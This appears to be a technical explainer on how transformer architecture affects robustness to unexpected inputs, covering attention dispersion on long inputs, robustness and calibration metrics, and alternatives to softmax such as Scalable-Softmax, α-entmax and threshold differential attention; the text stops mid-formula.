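# Architectural changes that make transformers more predictable on unexpected inputs

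## What counts as predictable behaviour on an unexpected input?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of items, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, and repeatedly mixes information between them to produce a prediction. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Most language models now use it, as do many systems for vision, speech and robotics.

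A transformer learns its behaviour from a finite set of training data. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it differs from that data in content, form, length or difficulty. Transformers can fail abruptly on such inputs, often while their output remains as fluent or confident as before. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of the ways transformers fail, lists when failures occur and how to predict them among the open questions. One response is to modify the architecture, which means changing the model's own computation or structure rather than its training data, its training objective or the software around it. Whether such a change makes a model "more predictable" depends on the meaning of the term, because people use it and its near-synonyms "robust", "stable" and "reliable" for at least four different properties.

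### From a sentence or an image to a prediction

Before a language model predicts what follows "The cat sat", a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed list. Common words usually have their own token, while rare words are split into several. Vaswani and colleagues used a list of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. Each token selects one row of a learned table. This row is the token's embedding, a vector of numbers (512 in the standard 2017 model).

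The embeddings carry no information about order, so the model adds a position encoding to each one. The 2017 transformer used sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths. Vaswani and colleagues also tried position vectors learned in training and got nearly identical results. They chose the waves because they hoped these would also work on sequences longer than any in the training data.

Then comes attention, the operation by which each token takes a weighted average of information from other tokens. Three learned matrices turn every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a logit, a raw score for how much the first token should draw on the second. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one, and the weighted average of the value vectors is the output. With all the queries, keys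 and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each query and key. Suppose that "sat" has logits, after the division, of 0 with "The", 2 with "cat" and 1 with itself. Softmax exponentiates them to 1, 7.39 and 2.72 and divides each by their sum, 11.11. The weights come to 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so about two thirds of what "sat" takes in at this step comes from "cat".

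Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the logits at a reasonable size. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. For $d_k=64$, the standard deviation is 8, and dividing by 8 reduces it to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this step softmax would saturate, leaving almost no gradient for training. A number that divides logits before softmax is called a temperature, and lower temperatures concentrate the weights on the largest logits. Halving the temperature in the example doubles the logits to 0, 4 and 2, and raises the weight on "cat" from 0.67 to 0.87.

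A real layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The 2017 model had eight, each with its own matrices, and joined their outputs. In a model that writes text, a mask sets the logits for later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight. Each token therefore draws only on itself and earlier tokens.

After attention, every token's vector passes separately through a small feed-forward network,

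$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\max(0,\;xW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2,$$

which in the 2017 model widens the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and narrows it again. Two further parts surround both steps. A residual connection adds each step's input to its output, so a layer adjusts the vector it receives and does not have to rebuild it. Normalisation rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard mean and spread. The 2017 model normalised after each addition; many later ones normalise before each step instead. The model repeats this pair of steps over a stack of layers, and at the end one more matrix turns the vector at "sat" into a logit for every token in the list. A last softmax converts those logits into probabilities, perhaps 0.4 for "on" and 0.2 for "down".

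Transformers need few changes to process images. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and treated each patch as a token. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel patches gives $N = HW/P^2 = 224\cdot224/16^2 = 196$ patches. Each patch holds $16\cdot16\cdot3=768$ colour values, which a learned matrix projects to an embedding. The model adds learned position vectors and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front. All 197 vectors then go through the same sort of layers as in a text transformer, but without a mask, so every patch can draw on every other. The model computes the label logits from the class token's final vector.

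If the same model receives a picture 512 pixels wide, it has 1,024 patches to process. The layers accept any number of tokens that fits in memory, but training produced only 196 position vectors for patches. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that these vectors "may no longer be meaningful" at a new resolution, so they interpolated the old vectors across the larger grid.

This example is typical of how transformers handle unexpected inputs. No step in the computation checks whether an input resembles the training data. The attention softmax assigns weights that sum to one even if no token is relevant, and the final softmax spreads a total probability of one over the available labels even if the picture shows none of them. So a transformer always produces an answer, and the formulas alone give little indication of whether it will be any good.

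### How an input can be unexpected

Seven kinds of unexpected input recur in the research. The examples in the table are for a language model or text classifier trained on ordinary prose, and an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs.

| Kind | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | A scanned page with misread letters: "The c4t 5at" | A cat in fog, or with camera noise |
| Differently styled | The same story in dialect or verse | A cat in embroidery |
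| Longer or larger | A whole novel, after training on single pages | A picture with five times the usual number of patches |
| Harder | A puzzle that takes twelve steps, after training on puzzles that take four | A cat almost entirely behind a curtain |
| Malformed | The word "cat" five hundred times in a row | A file with half its pixels missing |
| Adversarial | A synonym that a search program picked because it flips the label | A faint pattern that a search program computed for the same purpose |
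| Outside the task | Computer code, sent to a classifier of film reviews | An X-ray, sent to a classifier of pets |

The boundaries are loose, and a typing error could count as corruption or as malformed text. But some of the distinctions matter a good deal for measurement. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate corruption from attack by formula. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and corruptions $c$ that occur with some real-world frequency, corruption robustness is an average:

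$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\,\mathbb{P}(f(c(x))=y)\,\big].$$

Adversarial robustness is a worst case over all changes $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b}\;\mathbb{P}(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

A model may do well on average and terribly in the worst case, because random noise almost never matches the pattern an attacker would compute. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C to measure average performance. It contains the test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes of object, altered by 15 corruptions such as snow, motion blur and compression, each at five levels of severity.

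Researchers use separate test sets for unfamiliar styles and for difficult images. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), contains 30,000 images of familiar objects in unfamiliar textures and styles, including toys. For ImageNet-A, researchers downloaded many labelled photographs and kept those that an older network, ResNet-50, had misclassified, so the images are hard for that network but not necessarily hard in general.

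Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that one kind of robustness mostly does not imply the others. Robustness to synthetic shifts, which are made by altering existing images, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts, in which the images are unaltered but come from elsewhere, such as a new collection of photographs or neighbouring frames of a video. A model that handles added noise therefore needs a separate test on photographs from a new source before anyone can claim it handles those too.

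Statisticians instead sort shifts by which part of the relation between inputs and answers has changed. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same, as in most rows of the table. In label shift, the proportions of the answers change, for example when a clinic sees more of one disease in winter. In concept shift, the right answer changes, as when an election changes the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" Architecture helps least with concept shift, because no change to the computation can recover a fact that is in neither the training data nor the input.

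Accuracy is undefined for inputs outside the task. If a cat-breed classifier is given an X-ray, for example, none of its labels is correct, so the only good response is to indicate that the input does not fit the task.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

Predictable behaviour most commonly means that accuracy holds on unexpected inputs. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time on clear photographs would be right nearly as often on foggy ones. Most users want this, but it is difficult to achieve because fog removes information, and nobody could do well on a sufficiently foggy picture.

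Predictable behaviour can also mean stable behaviour, where small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output, whether or not the output is correct. One strict version is a Lipschitz bound, a number $K$ such that the output never moves by more than $K$ times the change in the input. With $K=2$, an input change of size 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.2. Hendrycks and Dietterich use a looser, empirical version, the flip probability. They generate sequences in which an image changes very slightly from frame to frame, for instance by sliding one pixel sideways, and measure how often the predicted label changes between neighbouring frames, regardless of which label is correct. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 neighbouring pairs, so a model that switches label at 3 of them has a flip probability of 10%.

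A model may also be predictable in the sense that it gets worse gradually enough for an operator to see trouble coming. Suppose two classifiers are tested at five increasing levels of fog. One has accuracies of 80, 76, 70, 62 and 52%, and the other has 80, 80, 79, 78 and 23%. Both average 68%, but an operator could roughly guess the first classifier's accuracy at a sixth level, and could not have foreseen the second's collapse from its first four results. This is a good reason to report accuracy at every level tested. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) does so for attacks that change each pixel's brightness by up to 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps on a 255-step scale, where many earlier papers reported only the result for 8.

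Finally, a model may be predictable because it signals that an input is unfamiliar or that its answer is likely to be wrong. The probability that the final softmax gives to the top answer is an obvious signal to use, but it can be badly misleading if read as the chance that the answer is right. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. The network was small and was not a transformer, but transformers use the same softmax at the output.

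A network can easily have some of these properties without the others. A program that labels every image "goldfish" has a flip probability and a Lipschitz bound of zero, because no change to the input changes its output. On a test set with equal numbers of 1,000 classes, it scores 0.1% in both clear weather and fog, so its accuracy doesn't drop, and its performance under any corruption is easy to forecast. If it gives each answer a confidence of 0.001, its confidence is also right on average. The program is still useless, and milder versions of it are a real hazard in this field, because many ways of making a network steadier also make it less responsive to changes that matter.

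Which property is more useful depends on where the model is used. A diagnostic model whose performance drops sharply on blurred scans may be tolerable if it flags them, since a doctor can take over. Flagging is much less useful when nobody can take over, and a slow, foreseeable decline in performance might then be better.

### Measuring each of them

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on ordinary data minus accuracy on shifted data. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A falls from 80% to 75%, a drop of 5 points, and model B falls from 90% to 76%, a drop of 14. The relative drop divides this by the starting accuracy, which gives about 6% for A and about 16% for B. A is more robust by both measures, although B is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

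A network can score better on corrupted images even if its accuracy drops just as much from clean images to corrupted ones. From AlexNet (2012) to the later ResNet-50, error on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 43.5% to 23.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption score, on which AlexNet counts as 100 and lower is better, fell to 76.7. When they subtracted each network's clean error first, the improvement disappeared, because the newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images only as a result of being more accurate overall.

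Effective robustness deals with this problem more carefully. It is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's accuracy on ordinary data would predict:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is ordinary accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is shifted accuracy, and $\beta$ is a baseline fitted to many models that had no special treatment. To obtain $\beta$, Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy $p$ to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and fit a straight line through the models on that scale. Suppose, for illustration, that the line subtracts 0.7 from the log-odds. An ordinary accuracy of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which becomes 0.69, and converting back gives an expected 66.5%. For 90% the expected value is 81.7%. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 66.5 = +8.5 points and Model B's is 76 − 81.7 = −5.7. B is the better model on both test sets, yet on this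 baseline it copes worse with the shift than a typical model of its quality would.

There is a trustworthy baseline to subtract only when models' ordinary and shifted accuracies fall along a line. For photographs they often do. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong correlations between the two across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training, on tasks from satellite images to wildlife cameras. The correlation was weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for a set of tissue slides. It may also be less reliable for language tasks, where *The Many Faces of Robustness* cites earlier work in which ordinary accuracy did not straightforwardly predict shifted accuracy.

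A model can also have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate on shifted inputs than the same model without the treatment. Taori and colleagues used small changes between neighbouring video frames to test networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked images). The networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but for the ResNet-50 models, accuracy on the worst frames was on average 8.5 points lower than without adversarial training. These models were less accurate on both ordinary and shifted frames, but the drop between the two was smaller than their lower ordinary accuracy would predict. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting relative robustness, which is the treated model's accuracy on shifted inputs minus the untreated model's. A useful change should score above zero on both measures.

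Confidence needs measures of its own. Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so that of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure departures from this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

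$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Say that a model makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its average confidence is 0.9 and 48 are right, so its accuracy is 0.8, a gap of 0.1. In the other 40 its average confidence is 0.6 and 24 are right, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the predictions gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were markedly overconfident, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports families of newer image models that are both accurate and well calibrated. An ECE describes only the data used to compute it. The corrections that Guo and colleagues propose assume that the tuning and test data come from the same distribution, and an unexpected input breaks that assumption.

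The usual measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one. For example, if two familiar inputs score 0.1 and 0.4 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.3 and 0.8, the unfamiliar input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, as does a program that gives every input the same score, because ties count as half.

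AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can do well on it with absurd confidence values. The digit classifier that was 91% confident about noise still got an AUROC of 90% on that noise when Hendrycks and Gimpel used low confidence as the unfamiliarity score, because it was usually even more confident about real digits. Subtle shifts were much harder to detect. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text got an AUROC of 61% on weblog text, with an average confidence of 93%.

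A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If 10 inputs in 1,000 are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will raise 9 true alarms and 99 false ones.

The last measure concerns selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines two quantities. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold moves gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose a model's ten answers are ranked from most to least confident, and the 6th, 9th and 10th are wrong. If the model gives only the top five, coverage is 50% and risk is zero. At eight answers risk is 12.5%, and at ten it is 30%. *Deep Neural Network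 Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes how an operator can either cap the risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise risk. With a risk cap of 15%, the model in the example can answer at most eight of the ten questions. As with calibration, a threshold that keeps risk under 15% on ordinary inputs may not do so once the inputs change.

### What makes a change architectural

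An architectural change alters the function the network computes or the set of functions it can learn. Examples include replacing softmax with another way of normalising attention, using a different position encoding, limiting the size of the weight matrices, and applying the same layer several times. Adding a spelling checker that cleans up text before it reaches the model is not an architectural change, because the network stays the same. The tokeniser is a borderline case. It is a separate program, but the embedding table has one row per token, so changing how text is encoded usually means changing the network too.

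Engineers could instead put their effort into four other remedies. They can collect more training data or more varied data; use augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, for instance with noise or different colours; use adversarial training; or make everything bigger, expecting robustness to improve with general ability. In Taori and colleagues' tests, more diverse data was the only remedy that helped on several natural shifts. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) suggest that quantity alone helps much less.

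The main argument for working on the architecture anyway is that a property built into the computation holds even for inputs that nobody collected. A Lipschitz bound guaranteed by the layers, for example, applies to fog, embroidery and corruptions no one has named yet. Data and augmentation help with the kinds of input that somebody anticipated, but sometimes with little beyond those. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite experiments in which networks trained on one type of blur did not generalise to other types.

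The argument against building a property into the architecture is that it also restricts the model, and can exclude good solutions along with bad ones. Convolutional networks, the older design for images, build into every layer the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which transformers mostly lack. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures without strong regularisation, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate. With 14 million to 300 million pictures, they matched or beat the convolutional networks. That comparison measured general accuracy, not behaviour under shift, but it suggests that a structural advantage measured at one scale may shrink or reverse at another.

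## Why does attention lose focus on longer inputs, and can it be kept sharp?

A long document can be an unexpected input even if every sentence in it is ordinary. A model trained on single pages was never trained to pick one relevant token out of a hundred thousand, and softmax makes this harder as the input grows. Each extra token adds a positive term to the denominator, which takes a little weight away from every other token. As the number of tokens grows, every token's attention weight shrinks towards zero, which is called dispersion. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that under fairly general conditions no amount of training can prevent dispersion.

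### The proof

Suppose that an attention head compares $n$ tokens, and that all their logits $e_1,\dots,e_n$ lie between $m$ and $M$. Write $\delta=M-m$ for the spread and $\theta>0$ for the temperature. The weight on token $k$ is

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\exp(e_k/\theta)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(e_l/\theta)}.$$

The numerator is at most $\exp(M/\theta)$. The denominator has $n$ terms, each at least $\exp(m/\theta)$, so it is at least $n\exp(m/\theta)$. Dividing one by the other gives

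$$\alpha_k\le\frac{\exp(M/\theta)}{n\exp(m/\theta)}=\frac{1}{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\theta}\right).$$

Swapping $m$ and $M$ gives a lower bound of $\exp(-\delta/\theta)/n$. If $\delta$ and $\theta$ stay fixed, doubling the number of tokens halves the upper bound on every weight.

This lemma assumes bounded logits, so it would not apply to a network whose logits kept growing with input length. The main theorem of Veličković and colleagues shows that this cannot happen in transformers with a finite vocabulary. A finite set of embeddings fits inside a closed and bounded region. A feed-forward layer is a continuous function, so it maps that region to another closed and bounded region. An attention layer outputs weighted averages, which cannot lie outside the region that contains the vectors being averaged. After any number of layers, the queries and keys therefore still lie in a region whose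 size does not depend on $n$. Their dot products have a fixed spread, so the lemma applies to every head. For any small $\varepsilon$, all the weights fall below $\varepsilon$ once $n>\exp(\delta/\theta)/\varepsilon$.

Besides the finite vocabulary, the theorem assumes continuous layers, a temperature that stays above zero, and heads that attend to the whole input. The last condition matters because a head that attends only to the most recent 500 tokens never divides its weight among more than 500, however long the input is.

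Small weights can be harmless when many tokens carry the answer. A thousand such tokens can each have a tiny weight and together have most of the total. Small weights are a problem for what Veličković and colleagues call sharp functions, whose output depends on a fixed number of inputs however many there are. Finding the maximum of a list is an example. Suppose a list has one large number and a great many copies of a smaller one. Once the large number's weight drops below the computer's rounding precision, a single head computes the same average for this list as for a list of the smaller number alone, so it must get the maximum of one of them wrong.

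### How soon it matters

The input length at which the theorem guarantees dispersion grows exponentially with $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of computer code to Gemma 2B, a small open language model from Google, and measured the spread $\delta$ in its attention heads. The average was 5.69, with a range of 2.28 to 14.78. In the larger Gemma 7B, the average was similar, at 5.82, though one head reached 32.74.

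A head with the average logit spread of 5.69 gives its top token the most weight when all the other tokens score equally, 5.69 below it. Among 4,000 tokens at temperature 1, that weight is $296/(296+3{,}999)$, or about 7%, since $\exp(5.69)\approx296$. Among 16 tokens, it would be 95%.

For the head with a spread of 14.78, the same calculation gives 99.8%, and the top weight could stay above one half up to about 2.6 million tokens. So under the theorem, some heads could stay sharp on any input they are likely to receive, while others could already be blurred on a single long file.

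Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with one attention head to return the label of the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten labels, and the training sets had at most 16 items. Averaged over ten training runs, accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 94.3% on 64, 81.3% on 256 and 53.8% on 1,024. On 16,384 items it was 12.4%, barely better than guessing. Plots of the attention weights show them concentrated on the highest-priority item in small sets and spread almost evenly across all items in large ones.

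This decline probably has another cause besides dispersion. The priorities always come from the same range, so the highest ones are closer together in larger sets. The expected gap between the two highest of $n$ such numbers is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.059 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. A head that was slightly inaccurate about priorities would pick the wrong item more often in a larger set, no matter how sharp its attention was.

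There is also less direct evidence from a full language model. When Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of increasingly long sequences, the entropy of the attention weights in its first layer rose. Entropy, $-\sum_k\alpha_k\log\alpha_k$, is zero if one token has all the weight and $\log n$ if all $n$ weights are equal. Since the highest possible entropy also rises with $n$, the rise shows that attention is spreading out, but not necessarily that it is approaching uniformity.

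### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature sharpens the attention weights. At a temperature of 0.5, the token with a score 5.69 above the 3,999 others gets about 96% of the weight, compared with 7% at a temperature of 1.

This works only if the right token has the highest logit. Suppose instead that a wrong token scores 5.69, the right one 5.5, and the other 3,998 score 0. At temperature 1, the right token gets 5.4% of the weight and the wrong one 6.5%. At 0.5, the right token gets 40% and the wrong one 58%. Both gain because the weight comes from the 3,998 irrelevant tokens. At 0.1, the right token falls to 13% and the wrong one rises to 87%, and at zero the right token gets nothing. The best temperature is in between and depends on how reliably the logits rank the tokens.

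Training does not easily stop attention from losing focus on longer inputs. Veličković and colleagues show that a head needs large weight matrices or large input vectors to produce a large spread in its logits, and large weights encourage overfitting, which makes a wrong ranking on new inputs more likely. Sharper attention also lets a small change in the logits shift a lot of attention between tokens, which conflicts with keeping outputs steady.

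Their own proposal, adaptive temperature, sets $\theta$ separately each time from the entropy $H$ of the weights. They collected cases in which the largest item had failed to get the highest logit, found the temperature that would have given it the most weight in each case, and fitted a curve:

$$\theta\approx\frac{1}{-1.791+4.917H-2.3H^2+0.481H^3-0.037H^4}.$$

An entropy of 2 gives a temperature of about 0.48. The method never raises the temperature above 1, so it can sharpen attention but not blur it.

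The method raised the trained maximum-finding network's accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% on 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% on 16,384, without retraining. These gains are small but statistically significant. In Gemma 2B, the same curve did not work when added after training, partly because a written number often takes up several tokens, so an attention head should not focus on only one. When Veličković and colleagues also used the curve during fine-tuning, the model did better on nearly all of thirty tasks that involve carrying out an algorithm in text. They call the method ad hoc and do not claim it escapes the theorem.

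### Scaling the logits with length

A fixed minimum temperature only postpones dispersion, but a temperature that keeps falling as the input grows can prevent it. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every logit by $s\log n$, where each head learns its own number $s$. This is the same as a temperature of $1/(s\log n)$. Since $e^{(s\log n)z}=n^{sz}$, a token that leads $n-1$ equal others by a gap $g$ gets the weight

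$$\frac{n^{sg}}{n^{sg}+n-1}.$$

If the lead $g$ is greater than $1/s$, the leading token's weight approaches 1 as the number of tokens $n$ grows. If $g$ is smaller than $1/s$, the weight approaches 0. With $s=0.2$, a lead of 5.69 gives the token 76% of the attention weight among 4,000 tokens and 87% among a million. Under ordinary softmax at temperature 1, the same lead gives it 0.03% among a million.

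Nakanishi found the logarithm by letting a language model learn a separate multiplier for every input length up to 1,024. The learned values fell close to a logarithmic curve. He then trained models of 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 20,000. Scalable-Softmax, or SSMax, kept the prediction error lower on long texts. When the task was to recall a seven-digit number hidden in a long text, the model with SSMax did fairly well at about ten times the training length, where the ordinary model failed. Adding SSMax to a model that was already trained helped much less and made predictions on short texts worse.

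The size of SSMax's benefit is uncertain. Before testing, Nakanishi changed a setting of the position encoding by a factor of 50 without retraining, which damaged the ordinary model even on short texts. SSMax may therefore have done better partly because it tolerates that change. However, *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that SSMax improved retrieval from longer texts with almost every position encoding tested.

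Too much scaling is also harmful. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified layer in which each token has similarity 1 with itself and $\rho$ with every other token. The similarities are multiplied by $\gamma\log n$, so a token's own term in the softmax is $n^{\gamma}$, while the other tokens together contribute about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, the other tokens dominate, every token receives nearly the same average, and the tokens' vectors become more alike. If $\gamma$ is above it, each token attends only to itself and the layer does nothing. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) describes the useful range in between, where attention concentrates on a bounded number of tokens and still depends on their content.

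How the critical factor grows with $n$ depends on the assumptions about the logits. Chen and colleagues show that it is $\sqrt{\log n}$ if the logits are independent Gaussian random numbers. They report that the Qwen language models use $\log n$ and that YaRN, a method for extending a model to longer texts, uses $(\log n)^2$.

### Giving most tokens no weight at all

Softmax cannot give any token a weight of exactly zero, so even the most irrelevant ones add up. A family of functions called α-entmax can. It assigns

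$$\alpha\text{-entmax}(z)_i=\big[(\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the threshold $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to one. Take $\alpha=2$ and logits of 2, 1.5 and 0. The threshold is 1.25, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Another thousand tokens with a logit of 0 would change nothing. With softmax, they would reduce the first token's weight from 57% to 0.7%.

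Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, prove that α-entmax avoids complete dispersion if the number of tokens above the threshold grows slowly enough relative to the input length $n$. This depends on the logits, and a head whose logits are all equal will still spread its weight evenly. Attention can also become too sparse, because random logits have a wider range in a longer input and a fixed threshold rule may then discard tokens that matter. Their version, ASEntmax, therefore multiplies the logits by $c_0+c_1(\log n)^{c_2}$, with $c_1$ and $c_2$ computed from the current token. A negative $c_2$ makes attention softer as the input grows. When they fitted scaling curves to individual heads of a 120-million-parameter model, the plain logarithm fitted many of them poorly. Nakanishi's neat curve came from multipliers shared by all heads,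 which would have hidden differences between heads.

After training on 64-token inputs, ASEntmax reached 95.3% accuracy at 65,000 tokens on a synthetic task of looking up stored pairs. For ordinary language modelling, Vasylenko and colleagues claim better retrieval at eight times the training length, a much smaller extrapolation.

Which tokens get zero attention has to depend on the input. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (Ram, Clarkson and colleagues, 2025) compared attention heads that keep only the highest-scoring tokens with heads that follow a fixed pattern, such as a window of neighbours. Heads that kept the highest-scoring tokens learned faster than full attention and generalised at least as well, while the fixed patterns brought no such benefit. The paper's theory and main comparison concern inputs like the training data, so this is only indirect evidence about longer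 inputs.

Threshold differential attention goes further and drops the rule that weights must sum to one. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, start from the fact that a longer input contains more chance matches. They scale all queries and keys to length 1, so that a score is simply the cosine of an angle, and ignore every score below a threshold that rises with the number of tokens $i$ seen so far. With the settings they used, it is

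$$\tau_i=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(i+1)}{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. For $d=64$, the threshold is 0.46 after 1,000 tokens and 0.60 after 100,000. If the scores of irrelevant tokens behave like random noise with a variance of at most $1/d$ and thin tails, each has a probability of at most $1/(i+1)$ of exceeding the threshold. With $i$ tokens, fewer than one gets through on average, however long the input. The head squares the excess over the threshold to get a weight. It then subtracts a second set of weights, computed in the same way from separate queries and keys, to cancel matches that are strong but uninformative.

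In a model with 162 million parameters, more than 99% of the attention weights were exactly zero, and the prediction error was practically the same as with softmax. The model found a number hidden in 4,000 tokens in 15% of trials, compared with 6% for softmax. With two hidden items, the scores were 82% and 0%. The model's much higher score with two items than with one is odd, and the two tests are evidently not comparable. Huang and colleagues also trained the models for 500 extra steps when extending them to longer texts, so these results measure adaptation as well as extrapolation. If the threshold is too strict, some heads give every token zero weight and stop contributing.

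The comparison may be the most useful part of their work, because they retrained the rival methods under the same conditions. The last four columns of the table show scores on long documents, and higher is better. Three are for summarization and one (Qasper) is for question answering.

| Method | Prediction error (lower is better) | QMSum | SummScreenFD | GovReport | Qasper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
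| Softmax | 3.120 | 10.29 | 7.25 | 3.78 | 8.82 |
| SSMax | 3.137 | 11.22 | 8.47 | 2.68 | 9.70 |
| α-entmax | 3.194 | 11.52 | 10.16 | 4.24 | 11.54 |
| Threshold differential attention | 3.119 | 11.46 | 9.13 | 5.24 | 11.41 |

SSMax beats softmax on three of the four long tasks but has a slightly higher prediction error at ordinary length. Nakanishi, by contrast, found a slightly lower training error with SSMax. Plain α-entmax does best on three of the long tasks but has the highest prediction error of the four methods. All the long-document scores are low, as expected from such small models, and it isn't clear that the ranking would hold in large ones.

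*TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data, points out that replacements for softmax need special implementations and cannot use standard fast code such as FlashAttention. Length scaling avoids this problem because it only multiplies each query by a number.

### When one input takes all the weight

The formula that causes dispersion can also cause the opposite failure, saturation, in which one token gets nearly all the attention. At temperature 1, a token whose score is $\delta$ higher than the equal scores of $n-1$ others has the weight $1/(1+(n-1)e^{-\delta})$, which is one half when $\delta=\log(n-1)$. This weight falls toward zero if the input gets longer while the lead stays the same, and rises toward one if an unusual input makes the lead much larger.

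In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) produced saturation with a very simple task. A small transformer had to decide whether every number in a sequence was positive. It was trained on numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When a test sequence contained the value 70, attention gave that number nearly all the weight, and the model answered that all the numbers were positive even when some were not. Models with no feed-forward layers failed in the same way. The models could still classify the individual numbers correctly, so the problem was that attention failed to combine this information. Neither raising the temperature nor using α-entmax consistently helped.

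This model embeds each number by multiplying a fixed vector by it, so the embedding of 70 is seventy times as long as that of 1. Because the inputs do not come from a finite vocabulary, the dispersion theorem's guarantee of bounded logits no longer applies. Ordinary language models process numbers as text. Naim and colleagues report that one such model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, handled large numbers in this task but failed on sequences longer than those in training. This suggests that saturation is a greater danger for models that take raw measurements as input than for those that process text.

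Their alternative, scaled signed averaging or SSA, replaces the exponential in softmax with

$$x\mapsto(1+b|x|)^{\mathrm{sgn}(x)\,p},$$

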